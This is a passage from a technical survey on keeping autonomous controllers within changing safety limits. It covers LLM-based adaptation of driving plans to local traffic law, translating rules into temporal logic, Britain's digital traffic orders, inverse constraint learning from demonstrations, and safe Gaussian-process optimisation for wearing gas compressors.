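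Another approach needs only a bound on the damage. *Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) starts with the set of states that the undamaged machine can reach in a given time, calculates how far the damage could push the machine off its intended path, and shrinks the set by that distance. If an undamaged ship can reach any point within 100 m and the damage can shift its path by at most 15 m, the ship can still reach every point within 85 m, whatever the exact fault. The calculation is quick enough to run on board and doesn't depend on the range of conditions covered in training. Its guarantee fails if the damage exceeds the bound, but in an emergency a crew or a diagnostic program may have a safe upper bound long before an exact value.

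## Driving plans adapted from written traffic rules

The adjustable policies and filters described so far take a new constraint as a number or an image, but traffic laws are written in words. "No right turn on red unless a sign permits it" contains a prohibition, a condition and an exception, and a driving system must determine when each applies. Researchers have begun to use large language models to interpret such rules, either during the drive or in advance.

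### LLaDA in New York

In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping if the way is clear, but New York City forbids this unless a sign permits it. *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LLaDA, a system that adapts a driving plan to such local differences without retraining.

LLaDA adapts a driving plan to local traffic rules using four texts: the current plan, the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene and a description of anything unexpected. In the main example, a car used to Californian rules plans to turn right at a red light in New York, and someone in the cross traffic honks at it. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reads the plan and the situation and picks one or two search terms. An ordinary text search then extracts the handbook paragraphs that contain those terms.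 GPT-4 reads only these paragraphs, because irrelevant text can make the new plan worse, and revises the original plan. The new plan is not to turn right on red unless a sign permits it. In a self-driving car, a separate planner turns this sentence into a path. An engineer only has to swap the handbook to prepare the car for another city.

As a driver's assistant, LLaDA corrects a driver only after the driver describes a problem. A Californian who doesn't know that New York's traffic rules are different has no reason to describe one. Li and colleagues leave automatic detection of such situations to future work.

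LLaDA's evaluation provides little evidence about whether the new plans are legal. Twenty-four participants each saw eight cases, with the relevant local law and LLaDA's instruction. They thought the instruction strictly followed the law in 70.3% of answers and found it very or extremely helpful in 82.8%. These reported percentages correspond to 135 and 159 of the 192 answers, so in at least 24 answers, participants found an instruction very or extremely helpful without rating it as strictly lawful.

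A second test ran a planner trained on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, on recordings from Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path fell from 0.63 to 0.62 m, and the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Both changes are tiny, and neither measure includes traffic violations.

The researchers also checked 50 examples each of four basic situations, such as a red light or a pedestrian crossing the street, and found no dangerous instructions. With only 50 examples of each, the true error rate in each situation could still be as high as 6%. The traffic rules for these situations are also much the same everywhere, so the check hardly tests adaptation.

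### Separating law from advice

A driver's handbook mixes legal duties with good advice, and a car that treats both alike will be too strict or too lax. *Driving with Regulation* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that separates the two. The system draws on Boston's traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten unwritten norms, such as taking turns where two lanes merge.

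GPT-4o, a model that can read images, describes the scene from the car's cameras and writes a search query. The system searches by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, rather than by matching keywords. It selects the most relevant paragraphs and then the five most relevant sentences within them. The language model sorts the applicable rules into mandatory rules and safety guidelines, and assesses every action the car could take. An action is compliant if it breaks no mandatory rule, and safe if it also follows the guidelines. For example, accelerating across an empty pedestrian crossing was classed as compliant but unsafe, while doing so with pedestrians on the crossing was classed as neither compliant nor safe.

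The boundary between law and advice isn't always clear. In one test scenario, a car on a through road passes a T-junction at constant speed. The benchmark counts this as non-compliant because of a handbook sentence that sounds more like advice than law, which tells drivers to make sure others are yielding even when they themselves may have the right of way.

Cai and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios and derived 76 scenario-action pairs from them. The language model judged 82% of the pairs correctly without the documents and 100% with them. One of its errors was to forbid passing a stopped school bus on a divided road, which Massachusetts allows. However, the researchers drew their scenarios from Boston's rules and the driver's manual, so the system had a good chance of finding the right passage.

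The system made three errors on 35 real scenes, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 2% and 23%. When the researchers switched the traffic-rule documents to Singapore's, the system correctly rejected a right turn on red. This was an easy test of adaptation, because a right turn in Singapore crosses oncoming traffic, like a left turn in Boston.

The system then ran in a car on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles, while a human drove. It took 2 seconds per decision with full explanations and 0.67 seconds with only rule numbers. A car at 15 m/s covers 30 m and 10 m in those times. Cai and colleagues consider this fast enough for choosing a manoeuvre, as long as other software handles steering and braking.

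### Translating a rule into temporal logic

The alternative is to translate each rule beforehand into a formula that a simple program can check. Temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, is a common choice. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of these methods, gives the example of a rule that a car facing a red light must eventually stop before the intersection. Basic temporal logic doesn't measure elapsed time, so "eventually" sets no deadline. Metric and signal temporal logic add time limits.

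Take the rule "when the light is green and the way is clear, drive on without delay". *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on monitoring automated systems, contains a similar traffic-light rule, which in simplified form is

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{green}\wedge\text{clear})\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,100]}\,\text{moving}\big).$$

G means "at every moment" and F with the subscript means "at some moment within the next 100 time units". The monitor starts a countdown from 100 when the light is green, the way is clear and the car is standing still. It ends the countdown if the car moves, and reports a violation if the countdown reaches zero first.

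The written rule requires the car to start "without delay" but does not specify a limit of 100 checks. That limit gives the car ten seconds to start if the monitor checks ten times a second, and one second if it checks 100 times a second, and either could pass for "without delay".

The formula also fails when a pedestrian steps in front of the car after the countdown has begun, a problem that a human reader of the sentence would not notice. The countdown continues, so the car has to either move or violate the rule. Replacing "moving" with "moving or not clear" fixes this. The duty then lapses when someone blocks the way, and a new countdown starts when the way is clear again.

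"Clear" needs a definition too, as does "when safe" in other rules. One programmer might require everyone to be at least 2 m from the car's path. Another might require that nobody be able to reach the path within 3 seconds. A child standing 2.5 m from the path and walking at 1.5 m/s could reach it in 1.7 seconds, so the way is clear under the first definition but not the second.

Engineers can propose such numbers, but only legislators, regulators and courts can settle what the law requires, and sometimes they already have. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) collects German rules on solid white lines from court decisions. One rule forbids stopping less than 3 m from the line, while another requires only "sufficient distance" when overtaking. The British government has drafted safety principles for automated vehicles. According to the *Response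 to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* by ITS UK, the country's transport technology association, these principles cover compliance with traffic rules. Someone will still have to turn principles like these into thresholds.

Once the formula is settled, checking it takes almost no computing time, and the check can also show how close the car came to a violation. The main drawback is that people have to revise the formulas whenever the law changes. Some software can rewrite a formula while the controller runs, but for traffic rules the new meaning has to come from the legal text.

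### Error rates in newer work

Language models can draft these translations. The 2025 review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* describes TR2MTL, an early system that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into metric temporal logic.

Zin and colleagues measured how often a later model, GPT-4.1, gets such translations right. They gave it 20 rules about solid white lines and asked for code in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. When the model translated directly, guided by 19 worked examples, it got 8 rules wrong. When the researchers first rewrote the rules in simplified English, it got 9 wrong. The best method, with 5 wrong, had the model identify who must or must not do what, describe the scene, and then write the code. Its lead over direct translation could easily be due to chance,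 because the two methods differed on only five rules, four of which favored the best method.

Many of the errors are small in the code but have large effects. One direct translation changed a lane for traffic going straight *or* turning left into one for traffic going straight *and* turning left. All three methods mishandled a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a plain prohibition that didn't specify when the car may go, because Prolog has no built-in way to express time.

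In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a different step, deciding which situations a law applies to. They split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, match each provision to tags such as "T-intersection". With ordinary retrieval, the model found 92.5% of the correct tags, but only 39.7% of the tags it assigned were correct. Their own method, which trains a short extra input for each tag, found 95.3% of the correct tags, and 76.3% of the tags it assigned were correct.

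Their software retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags, so a wrong extra tag can keep it from retrieving a provision that applies. For example, if the model wrongly adds "intersection" to a general rule about traffic lights, the software will not retrieve that rule at a pedestrian crossing between intersections.

Jian and colleagues also tested how well the model turned the retrieved law into driving requirements. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, roughly twice the scores of the best alternative. The score measures shared words rather than legal correctness. For example, "yield to oncoming vehicles" and "yield to emergency vehicles" are different duties, but they would score 0.75 because they share three of four words.

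The strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer of these errors than GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-8B. They still couldn't supply the missing thresholds, because the text doesn't include them.

### Britain's digital traffic orders

A rule needs less translation if the authority that makes it also publishes it as data. In Britain, local speed limits, parking bans, one-way streets and road closures come from traffic regulation orders, which are usually paper documents. *Digital traffic regulation orders D-TRO service* (2025), the government's guidance, describes a central store of digital versions, or D-TROs. Traffic authorities, such as county councils, publish the data themselves or through their software suppliers, and anyone can use it for free.

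Publication is not yet compulsory. Section 93 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets ministers require it in England and Wales through regulations that must state who receives the data, when and in what form. Days after the Act became law, Ames (2024) reported the first delay to these regulations in *Election to push back digital TRO launch*. GeoPlace, which manages address and street data for local government, said in slides that the final text was due later in 2025. In July 2025, a group of companies and transport organisations asked the government for a firm deadline (Moran, 2025, *Open letter calls for certainty on D-TROs*).

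The service opened to the public in test form after a private trial with more than 30 organisations, according to TransportXtra's *Transforming TROs* (2025). But on 29 September 2026 the regulations for England had still not gone before Parliament, according to AppyWay's *Everything UK councils need on Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*. AppyWay sells councils software for digital traffic orders and helped organise the open letter, so it has an interest in presenting the matter as urgent. It expects councils to have about 12 weeks to comply once the regulations pass, and says each highway authority in England will get £37,000 towards the cost.

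Even then, the data will have gaps. AppyWay says the duty will cover new orders from the compliance date, although the Act would allow ministers to include older ones. The Department for Transport's technical guide, *Digital Traffic Regulation Orders*, says the format can encode a significant majority of orders but not necessarily all, and may contain errors. Section 93 covers orders for particular places, not nationwide defaults. Wales, for example, lowered its default limit on most built-up roads from 30 to 20 mph in 2023 using a power that isn't on the section's list.

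A digital traffic regulation order (D-TRO) is an extract from the legal order and has no legal force. If a council lowers a limit to 20 mph and the data still gives 30, the limit is 20, and a car that drives at 30 because of the data will break the law. Delays matter most for temporary rules, because data about an overnight closure is useless the next morning. TransportXtra's *Digital TROs will make data freely available to drivers says DfT* notes that temporary speed limits and closures have not been updating automatically.

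Missing data is more dangerous than data that is obviously wrong. On the Cambrian line, nothing on board the trains distinguished a failed upload from a day without temporary speed restrictions. A road feed could avoid this by regularly sending the time of its last successful update, even when no rule has changed. A car could then detect when these messages stop and treat its rules as possibly out of date. If the data and a road sign disagree about a speed limit, the car can obey the lower limit and report the conflict. If they disagree about whether a street is open, it can take another route.

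### Where the process can fail

An amended rule has to pass through several steps before the car drives differently. If each of four steps works 95% of the time and they fail independently, all four work 81% of the time. Failures at different steps need different repairs, so a total error count is of limited use to engineers.

The first possible failure is a missed amendment. *MILD* (2026), a design for a driving assistant, keeps traffic rules in a store with version numbers because rules held only in a model's weights are expensive to maintain. Each version also needs the date it takes effect, because applying a new rule a week early is also wrong. Cai and colleagues found that their language model falls back on what it learned in training when the documents contain no specific local rule. If an amendment is missing from the store, the model may therefore apply the old law from memory, and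 nothing in its answer will reveal this. Engineers can check for this problem by asking the system about recently amended rules, with dates before and after the change.

Retrieval can also return the wrong passage. Jian and colleagues give the example of a search for "work zone" that finds general speed limits instead of the specific duties at roadworks. A system that keeps only the five most similar sentences may find a rule but miss its exception. MILD checks the car's plan against the same retrieved rules it used to make the plan, so a plan based on the wrong passage can pass the check. *DriveMCP* (2026), another driver-assistance design, records the passages behind each piece of advice, which lets an auditor find this kind of error after the drive.

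The model may misread even the right passage. In one of LLaDA's published examples, a Californian is driving on a German highway when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind. LLaDA's instruction is to move to the right. Li and colleagues count this as a success, but they also explain that having everyone move right is the American rule and not standard in Germany. When traffic on a German motorway slows to a crawl, cars in the left lane have to move left and all others right to open a corridor between them, so the instruction is wrong for a driver in the left lane. A good reason to translate permanent rules in advance, and leave live reading for unusual situations, is that a lawyer can then catch such a mistake before anyone drives.

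Finally, reading a rule correctly may not change how the car moves, as when Waymo's cars stopped for school buses and then drove on anyway. Jian and colleagues tested 20 self-driving systems from research institutions on real roads with simulated traffic, in scenarios designed to provoke violations. Seventeen crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to yield to pedestrians, emergency vehicles or others with priority. The researchers suspect that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid and don't represent who has the right of way. Such a planner cannot use a written rule about priority, even if the rule is read correctly.

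To detect these violations, the researchers put a monitor in the car that compared the car's actual path with the law. Such a monitor can detect violations that happen when the car fails to follow its plan, but it can detect those caused by a misreading of the rule only if its own version of the rule comes from a separate translation.

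## Inferring a constraint from compliant behaviour

Some constraints are not written down. For example, the drivers at a shuttle depot may all avoid a corner of the yard where lorries reverse, although no sign or manual mentions this rule. A controller trained to save time would cut through that corner. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such a rule from behaviour. It uses a known reward and demonstrations by an expert who obeys the rule to find what the expert avoided even though it would have increased the reward.

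*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a cartoon of two bridges. The lower bridge is the shorter way to the goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so a policy trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert knows about the lion and takes the upper one. The expert gets less reward by taking the longer route, which suggests that something rules out the lower bridge. The learner can then avoid that bridge without knowing the reason.

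### Two alternating steps

A widely used version of the method, which Konwoo Kim and others published in 2023, needs demonstrations of K tasks that share one unknown constraint, such as K different trips across the same yard. It starts from a guess ĉ that permits everything and then alternates between two steps. The first step trains, for each task k, the policy that earns the most under the current guess:

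$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\;J_{r_k}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\hat c}(\pi)\le\delta.$$

As in the constrained Markov decision process, J is an expected total, here of the reward r_k for task k or of the guessed cost ĉ, and δ is a small cost threshold. The second step compares these policies with the experts' policies, written with a superscript E, and picks the constraint that best separates them:

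$$\hat c=\arg\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J_c(\pi_k)-J_c(\pi_k^{E})\Big].$$

The best constraint penalises the learner as much as possible and the experts as little as possible. In practice, ĉ is a neural network trained to distinguish states visited by the learner from those visited by the experts. The training data includes states from the learner's policies in all earlier rounds, so that the network continues to penalise behaviour it has already ruled out.

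Suppose a trip through the corner of the yard takes 20 seconds and the drivers' way around it takes 30. In the first round, the learner drives straight through, and the second step marks that path as forbidden. In the next round, the learner clips the edge of the corner and needs 24 seconds. No driver does this either, so the marked area grows. The rounds continue until the learner's trips look like the drivers'.

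With a single task, the second step could also mark harmless places as forbidden because they are off the route. Drivers on other trips pass through some of these places, which shows that they are allowed. More tasks give a more precise constraint, but the first step has to train a complete policy for every task in every round.

### Why the result is a tube

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this procedure recovers the whole backward reachable tube of the demonstrator's machine. The rule the expert had in mind describes only the failure set, which is smaller.

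The proof starts from the fact that an expert who never fails also never enters the tube, since failure would follow. The best policies that avoid the failure set are therefore the same as the best policies that avoid the whole tube. Safe demonstrations look the same under either rule, so an observer can't tell from them which one the expert was following.

The next part of the proof shows which one the algorithm picks. In the first round nothing is forbidden, and the learner's policy includes enough randomness to have some chance of visiting every state. The network that best separates the learner from the expert then gives each state s the score

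$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)},$$

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. If the learner visits a state twice as often as the expert, the score is 0.69. If the expert never visits it, the score is infinite. The expert never visits the tube. If the expert's behaviour also covers every state outside the tube, the infinite scores mark the tube and nothing else.

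For the shuttle with good brakes (8 m/s²), the learned constraint would forbid any gap shorter than the stopping distance, v²/16. With worn brakes (5 m/s²), the constraint learned from the same drivers obeying the same rule would require a larger minimum gap, v²/10.

The proof assumes a perfect solver for both steps and an expert who covers every safe state. The second assumption is demanding because real experts don't move around at random. Qadri and colleagues relax it by pooling many tasks, but a safe state is still inferred to be forbidden if no task leads through it. The proof also assumes that failure is certain from inside the tube, but by the tube's definition it is certain only under the worst disturbance. An expert who faces milder disturbances could pass through part of the tube unharmed, and the learned constraint would then be too small.

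### An experiment with two simulated cars

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car whose state consists of its position and heading. The car has to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. Its default forward speed is 0.6, and a disturbance can push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The controller can adjust the car's speed and turning rate, each by up to 1.5 in either direction in the agile version and up to 0.7 in the less agile one.

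With these limits, an agile car facing the obstacle can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forward, so it can back away at the last moment. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the disturbance can push it into the obstacle at 0.5 unless it has turned away in time. The agile car's tube is therefore little larger than the obstacle, while the less agile car's tube extends well beyond it.

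For each version of the car, the researchers trained expert policies that knew where the obstacle was and collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They ran inverse constraint learning on each set and separately computed the true tubes from the equations of motion on a grid of eight million points. Each learned constraint resembled the tube of the car that had produced the demonstrations, and the less agile car's constraint was clearly larger. The researchers attribute the imperfect match to gaps in the demonstrations, whose number they limited because each one required training a separate policy.

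This is good evidence for the theorem, but it comes from a small problem with three state variables and one round obstacle. The effect may have gone unnoticed for so long because research on inverse constraint learning commonly uses agile simulated robots. For these, as for the agile car, the tube and the failure set are almost the same.

Anwar and colleagues reported that learned constraints transfer between machines. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to move too far backwards. A rolling robot and a copy of the original with two disabled legs then stayed within the same limit and earned about as much reward as an expert. For the rolling robot, the researchers had to restrict the constraint to position, because the two machines share few other state variables. That restriction probably helped, because a constraint that depends only on position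 can rule out only places where the expert never goes at any speed, which is close to the rule itself.

### When someone replaces the hardware

A constraint learned on a less agile machine is too cautious for a more agile one. If the depot collects its demonstrations on shuttles with worn brakes and then fits new brakes, the learned constraint still includes the longer stopping distance, and the shuttles drive more slowly than they need to. The constraint alone does not show that the extra distance came from the old brakes rather than the rule.

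The limits of a control device can have a similar effect. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, studied people who steer a robot arm with a joystick that can't move all its joints at once. A policy that copied them needed 100 seconds for a pick-and-place task. The researchers' method uses the demonstrations only to judge how close the arm is to its goal and lets the arm find its own movements. It completed the task in 12 seconds. But a method that discards the demonstrators' slowness does so whether the joystick or a speed limit caused it, so any real limit has to be given to the controller separately.

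When a constraint learned from a more agile machine is applied to a less agile one, the outcome depends on how the controller uses the constraint. Qadri and colleagues consider policies optimised over the whole run, which stay safe. The braking example extends their argument to safety filters. Suppose the demonstrations come from shuttles with good brakes, so the learned constraint forbids gaps shorter than v²/16. A shuttle with worn brakes approaches a closed gate at 15 m/s, and the gate is marked on its map.

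A planner that simulates the whole approach, using the correct braking deceleration of 5 m/s², predicts that the shuttle will enter the forbidden region unless it starts braking 22.5 m before the gate. The planner brakes there, and the shuttle stops in time. A filter that checks only the next state, ten times a second, does not intervene at 22.5 m, because the state a tenth of a second later is still permitted. It first intervenes when the gap is between 14.1 and 15.6 m. Even if the shuttle then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the gate at 8 to 9 m/s.

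On the original shuttles, checking one step ahead was enough, because a machine outside its own tube always has a safe action left. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses such a check while learning a constraint. Of the actions that lead to a permitted next state, the check picks the one closest to the intended action. Yang and Sibai then use the learned constraint to train a safety filter. In four simulated environments, this filter performed about as well as one trained with the true safety labels. However, a filter built this way depends on the hardware used in the demonstrations.

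Qadri and colleagues also expect a planner to be too cautious when the demonstrations come from a moderately agile machine and the new one is less agile. The braking example doesn't support this, since the planner starts braking exactly when it has to. More generally, the planner won't be too cautious if the old machine could do everything that the new one can. Any escape open to the new machine was also open to the old one, so the old machine's tube can't block it.

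It is safer to recover the failure set and then compute a new tube from a model of the new machine. Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint on several machines and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For brakes of 5 and 8 m/s², this leaves the constraint for 8 m/s², so the most agile machine limits how close the result can get to the true rule. Pooling the logs of a mixed fleet can have the same effect by accident, because a state counts as permitted once any vehicle has visited it. The worn shuttles in that fleet would then receive a constraint suited to the best brakes.

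Another suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the machine, much as Anwar and colleagues did with position. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) takes a related approach, separating a task's reward from a task-independent constraint so that a robot can reuse the constraint with objects that move differently. Designers still have to choose the right features. Inferring a reward instead of a constraint doesn't ensure transfer either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for many standard models of behaviour, even an arbitrarily small change in how the system moves removes any guarantee that the reward will transfer.

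### When someone amends the rule

Demonstrations recorded before a rule change reflect the old rule. If the speed limit drops from 15 to 10 m/s, a learner trained on last year's trips will infer that 15 m/s is still allowed, and adding more of those trips will increase its confidence in that inference. Someone has to remove the outdated demonstrations, which requires a date on every demonstration and knowledge of when the rule changed.

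Mixing old and new trips works better when an amendment loosens a rule than when it tightens one. When a rule is loosened, a few drivers who use the new freedom are enough to show that the newly permitted states are safe. When a rule is tightened, the old trips still show drivers in the newly prohibited states, which weakens the evidence of a prohibition. Suppose an unrestricted learner and the old drivers both spend half their time above 10 m/s, and the new drivers spend none. If half of all trips are old, the experts' share is 25% and the score is ln(0.5/0.25), or 0.69, which is weak evidence of a prohibition. If only one trip in a hundred is old, the score is 4.6, which is strong evidence but still not the infinite score that the theorem requires.

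Even a clean set of new demonstrations takes time to collect, and the demonstrators must already know and obey the new rule. Inference is therefore a poor way to learn about a published amendment, which a controller can get as text or data. It is more useful for learning unwritten local practices.

A learner may also mistake a habit that all the demonstrators share for a rule. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates two kinds of expert crossing a small grid, one preferring grass and the other rocks, with water forbidden to both. From 20 unlabelled trips, the method worked out both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that no expert had any reason to visit. Over 50 repetitions on such grids, about 13% of the squares it marked were permitted, and it missed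 about 5% of the forbidden ones. Drivers who keep to 10 m/s out of habit after the limit has returned to 15 m/s would mislead a learner in the same way.

A wrong assumption about the reward produces the same error. If a driver takes a longer road for the view and the learner assumes only time matters, the shorter road looks forbidden. Yang and Sibai point out that their method becomes too conservative whenever the expert departs from the assumed reference behaviour for reasons unrelated to safety.

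The method of Shah and colleagues considers only squares that no expert has visited, so if one expert enters a forbidden square even once, the method can never identify that square as forbidden. They acknowledge that it can't handle limits that experts sometimes break, such as speed limits. A learner that watched the ordinary cars pass the stopped school bus on East Oltorf Street would conclude that passing is allowed.

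One remedy is to have people rank the demonstrations. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations ranked by how badly they break the rule. This might make old demonstrations useful after a rule is amended. If a supervisor moves last year's trips at 15 m/s from the best group to a worse one, those trips become examples of what the new rule forbids. The supervisor has to recognise a violation but doesn't have to define it mathematically.

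### Getting more from fewer demonstrations

Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it helps to request the most informative ones. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) fit a statistical model that estimates both the boundary of the forbidden region and the uncertainty at each point. Their program finds the most uncertain point on the boundary and chooses a start and a goal for which the shortest safe path should pass through that point. It then requests a demonstration between them and updates the model.

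In simulations with a wheeled robot and three differently shaped forbidden regions, this method classified 99.6% to 100% of test points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% when the program chose starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter, the error rate fell from 5.8% to 0.8%. The method also made fewer errors than random choice on a real robot arm. After an amendment, however, it could request demonstrations in the wrong places, because the model's uncertainty is lowest where it has the most data, even if those data are out of date and its predictions there are wrong. Engineers would have to delete the affected demonstrations before using the method.

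Learning what is forbidden usually requires breaking the rules, at least in a simulator, or having records of someone who did. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses only safe demonstrations. The program learns from them how the machine moves, then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed run would have earned a higher reward than the expert's, the program labels it as a violation.

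If the driver takes 30 seconds to go around the yard and a predicted path through the corner takes 24, the program labels the faster path a violation because an optimal driver would have taken it had it been allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that any alternative that beats an optimal expert must break the constraint at some step, if the prediction is correct and the comparison includes future reward. The proof does not hold for an expert with inefficient habits, and the program would label every improvement on those habits as a violation.

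In four simulated mazes, the learned forbidden areas overlapped with the true ones by 71% on average, measured as the area in both divided by the area in either. The best earlier method reached 43%, although it also had access to data that could include violations. When a route planner used the learned areas, it spent 4% to 9% of its time in truly forbidden places, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. Even a planner that knew the true areas spent up to 6% of its time in them, because it cut corners. On five simulated walking robots, violations fell by 35% to 97%. This is a clear improvement, but a controller that must never break the rule would need far better results.

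### Rules about order

The methods above classify each state as allowed or forbidden. That isn't enough for a rule such as "avoid blue areas until you have reached a green one", because the same blue area is forbidden before the green one is reached and permitted afterwards. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) recovers such rules as formulas in temporal logic. It keeps the two alternating steps but replaces the neural constraint with a search that combines and alters formulas, favouring those that every demonstration satisfies and the learner's runs violate.

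In one test, the true rule required a robot to stay more than 0.2 from red areas at all times, and more than 0.25 from blue areas until it came within 0.08 of a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program recovered a nearly equivalent formula with distances of 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081, and 1.3% of runs that obeyed this formula broke the true rule. The program did worse with a rule to visit red, green and blue areas in that order, where 18.5% of runs that obeyed the recovered formula broke the true rule.

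A correct formula doesn't guarantee a compliant policy. Cho and colleagues also had a simulated gripper insert a peg into a shallow hole while maintaining contact. They learned the rule with holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, then trained new policies for tilts of 45 and 90 degrees. These policies broke the true rule in 63.3% of runs, mostly by small amounts. In a separate check, 11.2% of runs that obeyed a recovered formula broke the true rule. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from how the policies are trained, since training treats the formula as a penalty and accepts some violations for more reward. However, a real robot arm inserted the peg at three new angles while keeping contact, after four hours of further training for each angle.

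People can also read and edit a formula. If an amendment raises the required distance from blue areas from 0.25 to 0.4, an engineer can change that number and retrain the policy without collecting new demonstrations.

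## Tracking a moving safety limit: gas compressors that wear

Some safety limits depend on the present state of a machine, so they can't be found in any law or learned by watching careful operators. A centrifugal gas compressor, for example, which boosts the pressure in a pipeline, runs safely only within a certain range of gas flow. With too little flow it can go into surge, in which gas rushes backwards through the machine, and with too much it reaches its maximum speed or chokes. The manufacturer supplies a map of this range, and engineers can also estimate it during operation, but a good estimate requires measurements close to the edge of the range, where operators avoid running the machine.

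The safety limit also moves, so a measurement from last month may be wrong today. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) propose an algorithm for this situation, TVSafeOpt, in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*. TVSafeOpt extends SafeOpt, an older algorithm for limits that are unknown but fixed.

### Gaussian processes and SafeOpt

Both algorithms use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a quantity at untried settings and gives each prediction an error bar. Suppose an operator measures the safety margin, the distance to the limit, at a flow of 150 kg/s. For 151 kg/s, the Gaussian process predicts nearly the same margin with a narrow error bar. For 200 kg/s, the measurement is little help, so the error bar is wide. A function called the kernel determines how quickly a measurement becomes less relevant as the flow moves away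 from the measured value.

The prediction for a setting x has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). The algorithms use the pessimistic estimate

$$l(x)=\mu(x)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x),$$

where β controls the degree of caution. With a mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and √β = 3, the pessimistic estimate is 0.2.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs at least one setting already known to be safe and a bound on how much the margin can differ between neighbouring settings. If the pessimistic estimate of the margin at 150 kg/s is 0.2 and the margin can change by at most 0.02 per kg/s, every flow from 140 to 160 kg/s is safe. SafeOpt tries only settings that pass this test. Among those that could be the best or whose measurement could expand the safe set, it picks the one with the widest error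 bar.

Under its assumptions, SafeOpt will, with high probability, never try an unsafe setting and will find a setting close to the best it can reach. It can't reach a better setting that lies beyond a range of unsafe ones. Sui and colleagues evaluated it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where the aim is to help patients recover without causing pain.

SafeOpt keeps the highest pessimistic estimate it has ever calculated for each setting, so its safe set can only grow. This makes sense for a fixed limit, but when the limit moves, the set keeps settings that have become unsafe.

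### How TVSafeOpt discounts old evidence

TVSafeOpt adds time to the kernel, so a measurement loses relevance as it ages. Engineers also supply a bound L(t), the most that the margin at any setting can change between step t and step t + 1. The pessimistic estimate then follows the rule

$$l_t(x)=\max\Big\{\,l_{t-1}(x)-L(t-1),\;\;\mu_t(x)-\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_t(x)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the old estimate minus the largest possible change. The second is a new estimate from all measurements up to the previous step. A setting x stays in the safe set if l_t(x) − L(t) is at least zero. As in SafeOpt, neighbouring settings can then be added to the set based on x.

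Suppose a setting has a margin of at least 0.30 at step 0, L is always 0.05, and no informative new measurements arrive. The estimate falls by 0.05 per step and reaches 0.05 at step 5. Subtracting L leaves zero, so the station may still use the setting. At step 6 the estimate is zero, so subtracting L makes it negative and the algorithm drops the setting. If a measurement had raised the estimate to 0.25 at step 4, the setting would have stayed available through step 8.

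The algorithm's decisions depend heavily on L. If the engineers had cautiously entered 0.10, the algorithm would have allowed the setting only through step 2. If they had kept 0.05 while the true margin shrank from 0.30 by 0.08 per step, the algorithm would have allowed the setting through step 5, even though it would have become unsafe at step 4.

### What the guarantee assumes

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in TVSafeOpt's safe set satisfies every constraint at every step. Engineers choose δ, for example 0.05. The proof goes from each step to the next. If the true margin is within the algorithm's error bar at one step and can change by at most L(t), it must be within the widened error bar at the next step.

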